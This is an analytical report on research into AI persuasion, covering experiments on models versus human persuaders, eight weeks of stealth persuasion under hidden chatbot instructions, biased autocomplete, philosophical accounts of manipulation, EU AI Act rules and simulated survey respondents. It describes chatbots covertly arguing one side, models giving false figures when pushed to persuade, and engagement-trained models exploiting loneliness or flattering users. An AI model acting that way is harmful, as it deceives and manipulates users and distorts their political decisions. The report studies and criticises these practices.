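The finding that facts persuade best has not always held up. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction word for word and found no overall benefit. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Without the instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to do something, such as call their state representative. Conversations with more of this urging had bigger shifts, but those with more numbers and named sources did not. These correlations may not be causal, since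 a model may urge action mainly on people who already seem won over.

Research on conspiracy theories gives stronger evidence that facts persuade, and it also shows that persuasion can do some good. In 2024 Costello and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had GPT-4 argue against it. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another, whereas earlier attempts at correction had usually had modest effects. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether this was because people trusted a machine they took to be neutral, or enjoyed being listened to, by removing one possible cause at a time in a study of 2,193 Americans. Some participants were told in advance that the model would try to change their minds. Others had the exchange presented to them as a debate, got replies half as long, or received a single message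 answering their reasons instead of a dialogue. The effect persisted in all these versions, and it shrank substantially only when the model was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

Chen and colleagues object to experiments of this kind because forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at arguing in general. The objection has some force, but Costello and colleagues also found in the transcripts that belief fell further when the model relied on factual argument than when it relied on rapport or stories. If persuasion requires evidence but recent models already supply plenty of it unprompted, these findings are consistent with the mixed results of instructing models to use facts.

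Breaking news is a harder case because a model has less evidence to draw on. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes dialogues about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Republicans initially believed the conspiracy theories more strongly, but the paper found no reliable difference between the parties in how much the dialogues changed their beliefs. Other researchers have used models to talk people into conspiracy theories, so whether a model weakens or strengthens these beliefs depends on who writes its instructions.

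### Models against human persuaders

None of this shows that a model is more persuasive than a skilled human persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. British participants rated a policy, were assigned to chat by text with either a human or a model, and then rated the policy again. The control group chatted about a non-political topic.

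The researchers tried to make the human competition strong. They found their "selected laypeople" through a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

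| Human persuaders | Effect on listeners, in points | The models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the model and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No one in any group did better than the models' average.

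The researchers then limited the model to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, whereas the models had produced 294 words almost instantly. Under the limit, the model's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% range from −1.7 to 1.6, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The models therefore seem to win more through the volume of what they write than through rhetorical skill. However, listeners also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood under the limit, which may explain part of the drop.

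In the last experiment, after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model increased it by 21.3 pence. The sums are tiny, and people may be more generous with a bonus than with their own earnings. But the result is good evidence that a model can change what people do as well as how they answer a survey.

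Most of the effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who replied, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to an indistinguishable-from-zero 0.4. In the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift four and a half months later. A campaign would do best to hold its conversations shortly before the vote.

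### When the model has to wait for an opening

A company that secretly wanted to sway its users would have to slip its case into conversations about other things, because it could not pay them all to sit through a debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. The participants consented to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information.

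After four weeks of ordinary chatbot use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The chatbot was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. The other two groups used the chatbot without the instruction, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

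Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. From these figures, Velez and colleagues estimated that stealth persuasion would shift support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point (95% range −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

Much of the difference comes from how seldom the chatbot conveyed its argument. The user first had to mention something related to basic income, but only 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems and another 4.5% everyday money and work. The chatbot then raised the subject in 11% of the conversations that seemed to offer an opening. When it was meant to argue against basic income, it often began by granting the policy's benefits. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of the subject. The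 researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested economic topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the stealth group still never encountered basic income.

It is possible to work out the effect on the people whom the argument did reach. Among those who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction made no difference to anybody else, the average effect is made up like this:

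0.034 = 0.51 × (effect on those reached) + 0.49 × 0

The effect on those reached is therefore 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is twice the overall figure and still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. So rare exposure cannot be the whole explanation. (If a vague mention of basic income also swayed people, the effect of a real argument would be smaller still.)

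The argument was also shorter in the stealth conversations, where the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but people in the stealth group had often read the argument some time earlier, possibly weeks before. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours, the effect on those reached was about 0.14. This group was not random, but the figure suggests that timing explains some of the tenfold gap. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the stealth effect was very small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

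In another test on the same platform, run before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. It gave the rest a balanced account.

| Topic | How the topic came up | What the chatbot did | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
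| Basic income, eight weeks | Now and then, in ordinary use | Slipped in a sentence or two | 0.034 |
| Social media, about one week | Researchers paid people to discuss it | Argued one side and hid its aim | 0.17 |
| Basic income, one conversation | The final survey included it | Argued openly against the person's view | 0.36 |

The social media effect was still 0.10 three weeks later but faded to an undetectable 0.03 after nine. Velez and colleagues treat this test mainly as proof that their chatbot could persuade. It also shows that hiding the aim does little to prevent persuasion once people are talking about the subject. A chatbot that gives slanted answers to political questions is closer to this case than to the one where it has to steer a chat about holiday plans towards welfare policy.

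People in the stealth group rated their chatbot slightly higher for "trying to persuade" them and for bias than people with the ordinary chatbot did, by about 0.13 and 0.12 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company using such a chatbot would risk losing customers, especially if it tried harder to persuade them. That is plausible, but the stealth group trusted their chatbot as much as the others did and sent it about as many messages. The small differences in average ratings also do not show that many people realized the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Participants knew they were in a study, so they may have been more watchful than ordinary users.

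Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have less influence than they found, or more. They chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, they paid people to keep chatting, and they added features that brought up the economy. A company that tried to shift views on abortion in ordinary use would probably achieve less. But a determined company could train a model for persuasion, whereas the researchers only added an instruction, or it could feed the model biased sources. It would also have users who had relied on its product for years instead of a month.

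### Suggestions while people write

A writing assistant can influence people's views on a subject they have already chosen to write about. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a GPT-3 writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reported that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without one. They were also more likely to hold the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

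Later experiments found the same effect on more serious subjects. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on 2,582 people, whose views moved towards the positions in the assistant's suggestions, although most of them did not notice its bias. The work was published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers expected a warning to protect people, but explaining the bias before or after the task made no difference, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

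*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people work with such an assistant, offers a possible reason why a warning would fail. It reports that participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, so they didn't feel that anyone was pushing them. But the assistant had chosen which ideas they got to consider. Someone who is asked about the death penalty and sees four good points against it may sincerely agree with all four and never think of the points in favour. The researchers compare this to the way news organisations influence which issues the public finds important. They don't claim to have proved the cause, and the strongest conclusions apply to assistants with a built-in opinion.

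Participants in these experiments still wrote on assigned topics, and outside the experiments people may mostly use autocomplete for emails about meetings. But someone who does write a letter to a newspaper or a post about a referendum sees the suggestions while deciding what to think.

### How often does politics come up?

A model can change people's political views considerably when they are discussing politics with it, but it has hardly any effect when it covertly introduces politics into a conversation about something else. The risk to an election therefore depends on how many people start political conversations with models. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues in a broad sense, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked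 for a recommendation on how to vote. On Velez's own platform, 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterm elections.

These are shares of conversations, not of people. Someone who has ten conversations a week with a chatbot will have about a hundred in the ten weeks before an election. At 0.51%, about one of those conversations will be about the election for every two such users. Users vary a lot around this average, since people who follow politics closely probably account for many of these conversations, and their minds are usually the hardest to change. But when an undecided voter asks a chatbot about the candidates the night before the vote, the voter has raised the subject and the answer will be fresh in their mind when they vote, so a slant could have effects similar to those the survey experiments measured.

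Small effects can also matter when the vote is close. Suppose half the voters in a referendum use a chatbot whose hidden instruction shifts their support by one percentage point, Velez's central estimate for stealth. The overall result would move by half a point, enough to reverse a vote of 50.3% to 49.7%. The true effect may well be zero, or less than one point on a question that people have argued about for months. But a campaign would gladly pay for half a point, and the company running the chatbot could write the instruction in a few lines of text.

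The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of heavier use. Velez and colleagues found that people whose earlier conversations offered the most opportunities for persuasion were no more persuaded than the rest. But even these people averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks, so the finding is weak evidence about somebody who discusses the news with the same chatbot every evening for a year.

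## When is persuasion by a language model manipulation?

Whether a model manipulates someone depends on how it influences them, not on how much, since honest argument can also have a large effect. One open conversation about basic income changed people's views about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden suggestions did, yet many people would object more to the hidden suggestions.

Philosophers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which means giving people reasons they can weigh for themselves, and from coercion, which means leaving them no acceptable alternative. Some influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion is harmless, so manipulation can't be defined as everything in between. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, which gives the employer little information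 about what the applicant is normally like, but which few people would call manipulation.

It is easiest to compare definitions on the same cases. Suppose a city is about to vote on a cap on rent increases, and voters there meet five kinds of influence:

- The *open advocate* is a chatbot on a landlords' association's website. It announces that it will argue against the cap, and it uses only true facts.
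- The *false advocate* is the same chatbot, except that some of its claims are false.
- The *stealth assistant* is a general-purpose chatbot with a hidden instruction to slip in arguments against the cap when someone asks about, say, moving house.
- The *accidental slant* is another chatbot's tendency to favour the landlords' side when people ask about the cap. It comes from the training, and nobody intended it.
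- The *fear message* is a text that a campaign's model writes for one tenant after learning that she is afraid of losing her home. It warns her that a cap would make her landlord sell the building.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as a hidden influence that someone intentionally imposes on another person's decisions. In their example, graphic warnings on cigarette packets are not a hidden influence, because smokers can guess that health officials want to put them off smoking, even if few know the psychology behind the warnings. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that smokers would drink instead, the influence would be hidden and smokers would rightly feel manipulated. The same distinction applies to chatbots. Users don't need to know how a model computes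 its answers, but if an assistant helping someone move house is secretly working for landlords, its influence is hidden, because the user assumes it isn't working for them.

The usual objection is that people also manipulate each other openly. People often recognise a guilt trip, and buyers may know why an estate agent has baked cookies before a viewing. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who notices the influence and can resist it has merely acted on bad reasons, while a person who can't resist it has been coerced. This reply stretches both terms, since giving in to a sulking friend is hardly coercion.

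*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) treats manipulation as trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should fit what a person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulation in this sense doesn't require a lie. A charity manipulates its donors if it fails to mention how much of its income goes on salaries. In another of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job so that she will be too anxious to argue. The danger to her job is real, but it has nothing to do with the holidays.

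Nagging and emotional blackmail are difficult cases for Noggle's account, because they can work without giving anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle has since replied that such pressure leads people into another kind of mistake, acting against their own better judgement. A bigger difficulty in applying the account to language models is that it requires a manipulator to be trying to lead someone astray. On this account, a campaigner who sincerely believes a false claim about rents does not manipulate anyone by repeating it, and a model may produce the same claim without anyone having tried to mislead.

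A third family of accounts describes manipulation as bypassing reason. Taken strictly, this covers little besides subliminal messages and conditioning, and misses most of what people call manipulation. But if bypassing reason includes any influence that isn't an argument, the definition covers too much, such as a touching photograph or an appeal to imagine yourself in someone else's place. The philosopher Massimo Renzo avoids this dilemma by replacing "bypassing" with "undermining". On Renzo's account, the manipulator uses a person's reasoning but intentionally interferes with it so that the person responds badly to the reasons they have. The objection to such accounts is that philosophers disagree about which reasons count. They might be the reasons a tenant actually has to oppose a rent cap, or only those that follow from what she already believes.

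In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) counts an influence as manipulative if it is meant to be effective and its method wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the other person. This doesn't require an intention to mislead. One of Klenk's examples is a campaign that chooses pictures of foreign-looking people for its advertisements because those pictures perform best. The campaigners may not want anyone to believe anything false. They resemble what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls a bullshitter, someone who, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether a statement is true.

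Klenk acknowledges that this account needs a fuller explanation of what "revealing reasons" involves, and that it might classify every generative AI system as manipulative, which would make it useless for telling good uses from bad ones. To detect indifference, Klenk suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. This is nearly impossible with a human campaigner but fairly easy with a language model, because an auditor can put the same question to the same model twice, once with the campaign's instruction and once with an instruction to inform, and compare the answers.

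### How the accounts judge the five cases

| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery | Undermining reason | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open advocate | No | No | No | Only if it would have used anything that worked |
| False advocate | Yes, if the landlords mean to mislead | Yes, if they mean to mislead | Yes, if they mean to mislead | Yes, if they don't care what is true |
| Stealth assistant | Yes | Yes, if it leaves out the other side on purpose | Probably, since users can't allow for the source | Yes |
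| Accidental slant | No | No | No | Only if the training rewarded something other than good reasons |
| Fear message | Yes, if she can't tell that it plays on her fear | Yes, if the fear is unfounded or beside the point | Yes, if it is meant to cloud her judgement | Yes, if the campaign chose fear because it works |

The open advocate leaves out the case for the cap, as any advocate on its side would, but visitors know to look elsewhere for the other side, whereas the charity's donors had no such warning. Only Klenk's account might condemn the open advocate, depending on how the landlords built it. They might, like Hackenburg and colleagues, have it send whichever draft reply a second program predicts will persuade most. Such a reply may be true and relevant, but it wasn't chosen for that reason. It seems too harsh to judge such a chatbot as severely as a liar. Still, Klenk's account identifies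 a real danger, because the same method may also select false replies, and it did make the models somewhat less accurate.

The stealth assistant is the worst case, even if every sentence it adds is true. Susser and colleagues also distinguish between manipulating someone and using a manipulative practice. Someone has been manipulated only if the influence affected their decision, whereas a practice is manipulative if a reasonable person would expect it to have that effect. Many people in Velez and colleagues' stealth group never saw any mention of basic income. A company that used such an assistant on its customers would not have manipulated those who never saw its message, but it would have been trying to, and its failure to reach them would do little to excuse the attempt.

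Whether the fear message is manipulative depends largely on the facts. If rent caps do lead landlords to sell, a tenant has good reason to consider this before voting, and the message isn't manipulative just because it frightens her. It becomes manipulative if the model would have sent it whether or not it was true, or if the model mentions eviction to make her too anxious to consider anything else. By Susser and colleagues' standard, the message may be manipulative even when true. They judge the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's practices manipulative because voters were unlikely to know that its advertisements were tailored to their "inner demons", even though they don't know whether the advertisements worked.

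Under most of the accounts, an accidental slant is not manipulation, which seems right as far as blame is concerned. But users get the same one-sided answer as they would if the slant were deliberate. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, argue that deception is increasingly built into default settings, automated suggestions and ordinary conversation, where it is harder to notice than a misleading button on a website. They suggest adding friction, such as tools that help users step in. A warning may have little effect, though, since telling people about a writing assistant's bias did not stop it from shifting their views.

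Manipulation isn't always wrong. Nearly everyone would let the police trick a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Many philosophers therefore hold that there is a presumption against manipulation, which strong reasons can outweigh. They base the presumption on the harm manipulation does, its interference with people's control over their own decisions, or its disrespect for them. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers".

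A good cause will rarely justify a manipulative chatbot, because honest methods often work too. For example, a health agency might want to talk people out of a dangerous conspiracy theory without revealing its purpose. It would gain little or nothing from the secrecy, because Costello and colleagues' model still worked when people knew its aim in advance.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

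Three of the four accounts, as presented, require someone who intends to hide, trick or interfere. A language model has goals in the sense that its training and instructions steer it towards certain results, but whether it intends anything is disputed. One response is that only people manipulate and that models are their tools. This works for the stealth assistant, because somebody wrote the hidden instruction, but it fails if a developer trains a model only to keep users talking and the model learns to exploit their loneliness, though nobody planned it.

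Some philosophers therefore say that such systems manipulate in a looser sense. Klenk's account can support a stronger claim if it is read in terms of function. The function of a "watch next video" button is to keep people watching, and a chatbot's flattering reply can likewise have the function of keeping people chatting, whatever goes on inside the model. Tarsney (2024) argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to each other. There is a good case for this, since a company can test a model's behaviour before releasing it, and people can't test each other in that way.

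*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, does not consider intention, because auditors cannot determine it from a transcript. They compare what the system told the user with documents, tool records and other facts. If a chatbot says it checked a figure but the record shows no check, it has misrepresented what it did, regardless of intention.

This would catch the false advocate but not a stealth assistant that says only true things. Klenk doubts that anyone can recognise manipulation from a text alone, since a sentence such as "you promised to give it to me" can be a guilt trip or an innocent reminder. To catch the stealth assistant, an auditor would need to see the system prompt and find out what the training rewarded. If the company hands over those records, they are easier to interpret than a person's motives.

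### Who is responsible?

Suppose the landlords' association hires a campaign firm, which instructs a commercial language model to be as persuasive as possible. The chatbot gives voters false figures about what happened to rents in other cities, though nobody asked it to. The association is the client, the firm is the deployer and the company that trained the model is the developer. Each can truthfully say it did not intend to deceive anyone.

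That is not enough to clear them. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate others by intending to get them to do something and being reckless about how. The association and the firm wanted votes and didn't check how the chatbot was winning them. The published experiments have found that methods that make models more persuasive tend to make them less accurate, so neither can claim to be surprised by the false figures.

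The association, the firm and the developer are responsible for different things. The association decided what it was paying for, and could have asked for accurate claims as well as results. The firm wrote the instruction and could have read a sample of the conversations. The developer could have measured how often its model makes false claims when told to persuade, published the result, and restricted such uses if the rate was high. A developer that lets anyone download its model has far less control over it after release, so it has more reason to test it beforehand.

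None of them is less to blame because the others are also at fault, since blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among them. If the firm was careless, that does not excuse the developer's carelessness. But in practice a voter who complains may be sent from one to the next, so it is better to assign the duties before anything goes wrong. A contract could require the client to put its name on the chatbot and the deployer to keep and check the conversations.

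What a developer knows also matters. A developer that has never tested its model for an accidental slant is at most negligent. Once the developer or someone else has found a slant through testing, leaving it in place is a decision, though the slant may still fall short of manipulation.

### Could fair conversations add up to an unfair election?

All these accounts judge one influence on one person. A critic of AI companies can accept that every conversation is honest and still object to the total. Imagine that the most popular chatbot openly gives each user the same true and well-argued case against rent caps. The argument that this would be wrong has four premises:

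1. A few companies' models talk with most citizens.
2. The influence of one model on many people does not cancel out, as the influence of many separate persuaders does.
3. Citizens cannot inspect this influence or effectively contest it.
4. Political equality requires that nobody have large and unaccountable power over how everyone else makes up their minds.

It follows that these companies' influence threatens political equality even if no single conversation wrongs the person in it.

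The first premise is only partly true so far. A few companies' chatbots reach a huge number of people, but only a minority of their use involves news and politics. If the premise is about political conversations, it describes a possible future better than the present.

The second premise is a matter of statistics. Suppose that persuasion shifts each voter's view by a random amount, up or down, with a standard deviation of σ, and that the shifts of any two voters have a correlation of ρ. The average shift across n voters then has a standard deviation of

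σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose a million voters each have a conversation that shifts their opinion, and the shifts have a standard deviation σ of two points. If each voter talks with a different friend and the friends' opinions are unrelated, the correlation ρ between the shifts is 0 and the average opinion typically moves by 0.002 points. If they all talk with one model that has one slant, ρ is 1 and the average typically moves by two points. Even if ρ is only 0.25, the average typically moves by one point. Adding voters reduces only the part of the shift that they don't share, just as adding simulated respondents to a silicon sample doesn't remove its bias.

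Friends' opinions are also related, since people follow the same news and parties, so the premise does not show that chatbots are unique. Television stations and newspapers have the same kind of shared influence, which is one reason many countries limit who can own them.

That makes the third premise important. When a television station runs a slanted report, the other side can watch it and reply the next day. A chatbot answers in private, and may answer the next person differently. Users can ask it for the opposing case or look elsewhere, but they can't object to an instruction they don't know about.

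The fourth premise concerns power that nobody can check. People who reject it point out that political influence has never been equal, and that owning a newspaper or being a good speaker has always helped, but the premise does not demand equal influence. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, associated today with Philip Pettit, unchecked power is objectionable even if its owner chooses not to use it. Someone who thinks only actual interference matters will want to see a slant before objecting.

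The most common reply to the argument is competition, since users who dislike a slant can switch to another chatbot. The slight loss of goodwill in Velez and colleagues' stealth group gives this some support. They add that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate. But people can't leave because of a slant they haven't noticed, and many choose a chatbot for its coding ability or price.

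Competition also reduces the shared influence only partly. If five equally popular chatbots had unrelated slants with a standard deviation of two points, the average shift across voters would still typically be about 0.9 points (2/√5). The shift would be larger if the slants mostly pointed the same way, as Törnberg and Schimmel found for six models on American survey questions. It would be smaller if rivals leaned in opposite directions, as Grok and GPT did when Convovo asked them whom to vote for. The opposing effects might then cancel out overall, but each chatbot's users would hear mostly one side.

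*Audits* answer the third premise more directly, because researchers can inspect on behalf of citizens who can't. Outside researchers have published audits of political slant in recent years, but they send test questions and don't see what real users are told. They could easily miss an instruction that applied only in one city during the last week of a campaign. Auditors would have a better chance of finding it if they had access to system prompts and a record of every change to them, but an audit only helps if someone can then force the company to act.

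Another reply appeals to free speech. A newspaper may support a candidate, and it is not obvious why a software company may not. A government that banned slanted answers would also have to decide what counts as slanted, which would give it the power that the argument is meant to deny to companies. This objection is serious against rules about content, but much weaker against rules that make a company say whose side its product is on, as newspapers usually do. A company that advertises its assistant as having no agenda can hardly defend a hidden agenda as its editorial voice.

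*Listeners* have an interest in good arguments, too. If a chatbot convinces millions of people that a vaccine is safe by showing them the evidence, they benefit, and it would be perverse to withhold that evidence to keep everyone's influence equal. The same goes for a sound argument against rent caps. The collective argument therefore can't justify making models less convincing across the board. It still applies to a model that gives good arguments for one side and omits equally good ones for the other, because its users miss arguments they would want to hear. This gives companies a reason to present the best case for each side, and governments a reason to keep the market open and models' instructions open to inspection.

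### What European law forbids and requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

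A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It also applies only where the harm is significant. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Because of the words "or the effect", a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to distort behaviour, and the Act's preamble adds that there need not be any intention to cause significant harm. On this point the law is closer to Klenk than to Noggle. But the Act's harm condition excludes most political persuasion. The preamble mentions harm to physical or psychological health and to financial interests. Someone who votes against a rent cap because a chatbot misled them has made a worse-informed decision, but it is hard to show that this one vote seriously harmed anybody. The collective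 argument is about damage to the public as a whole, which does not fit well into a test of significant harm to persons or groups.

The open advocate is therefore legal, and the stealth assistant probably is too, unless a regulator can show significant harm. The false advocate might break the law if its claims led tenants to give up their homes, for instance. The fear message could fall under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities if it took advantage of the tenant's poverty, but fear is not one of the vulnerabilities the ban lists. The accidental slant involves no purposefully manipulative technique.

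Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires disclosure, and most of it has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act also requires a label on AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) states that the purpose includes "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation".

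Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a way that software can detect. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The extension applied only to this marking, not to the duty to tell people they are talking with a machine, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

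Under these rules, users learn that they are talking to an AI but not whom it is working for. The stealth assistant can comply with Article 50 by saying it is an AI system and still argue against the rent cap. Susser and colleagues would still call the influence hidden, because the user would be mistaken about its purpose. To close the gap, a law would have to require disclosure of any instruction to favour one side and of who paid for it.

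The Act's list of high-risk systems comes closer to covering political persuasion. It includes systems intended to influence election outcomes or how people vote, but not tools that only help a campaign organise itself. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The same law banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but added no ban aimed at political persuasion.

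Even from December 2027, whether a system falls in the high-risk category will depend on what its provider intends it for. The category would cover a chatbot built to win votes against the rent cap but not a general-purpose assistant with an accidental slant, although many more voters may ask the assistant about the cap.

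## How accurately do simulated respondents predict what people say?

Before a campaign sends out a chatbot to argue against a rent cap, it can test the arguments on simulated voters. The test is useful only if simulated voters answer as real ones would. Researchers have studied this many times, and their results seem to conflict. One team found that digital twins predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as those people repeated their own answers. Another found that language models predict a person's answer no better than a simple table of what similar people usually say. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the teams were trying to predict different things.

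### Four things a simulation can predict

A pollster who simulates the adults of Ohio might want to know any of these:

- The *population average*, such as the share of all adults who support a rent cap.
- The *spread of answers*, meaning how many people are strongly in favour, mildly in favour, opposed or unsure.
- The *differences between groups*, such as how much more popular the cap is with tenants than with homeowners.
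- *One individual's answer*, such as whether a particular tenant supports the cap.

A simulation can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a town has equal numbers of tenants and homeowners, and the simulation makes tenants too keen on the cap and homeowners too hostile:

| Support for the cap | Tenants | Homeowners | Whole town | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
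| Simulation | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50 points |

The total is exactly right because the two errors cancel out. A newspaper that checked only the total against a real poll would conclude that the method works. But a campaign for the cap that looked at the group figures would give up on the homeowners, even though two in five of them support the cap.

The errors cancel only because the groups are the same size. In a second town where each group holds the same views but 80% of people are tenants, real support is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56%. The simulation gives 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 25 = 65%, which is nine points too high, even though the same method matched overall support in the first town exactly.

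The best way to predict individuals can give a wrong description of the town. If you know only whether each person rents or owns, you will be right most often by guessing "support" for every tenant and "oppose" for every homeowner. These guesses are right 60% of the time, but they imply a gap of 100 points between the two groups. A simulation that drew its answers at the true rates would describe the town perfectly but match individuals only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that gives each simulated person their most likely answer will therefore make each group look more uniform than it is, an error called *flattening*, and can exaggerate the differences between groups.

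Errors for subgroups can cancel out, so a simulated total can be close to the real one even when the subgroup figures are not. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an earlier test in which simulated totals on common political questions were within four percentage points of the real ones, but the errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Verasight is an American company that surveys real people for its clients, so it has a commercial interest in finding such errors.

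### Population averages

Simulations are most accurate when predicting average answers to familiar questions. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer as respondents to the American National Election Study, which Argyle and colleagues had used with GPT-3. ChatGPT's average scores were close to the real respondents' from 2016 to 2020.

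In Verasight's tests, accuracy depended on the model and the question. The first test compared 1,500 real respondents with 1,500 simulated ones on approval of Donald Trump, voting for Congress and a less familiar topic, housing zoning. Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT* reports that the average error ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points depending on the model. In a later test, described in Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the simulation was about two points off on Trump's approval and voting for Congress, which is within the sampling error of an ordinary poll of 1,000 people. On less familiar questions it was up to 12.8 points off.

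Familiar questions are easier partly because the answers are in the model's training text. News sites publish polls of presidential approval every week, so a model can produce a good estimate by repeating figures from that text. Researchers call it *training leakage* when a study's questions or results appear in the text a model was trained on. Leakage inflates the model's apparent accuracy. The estimate can still be correct, but a pollster gains little from a simulation that repeats polls anyone can look up.

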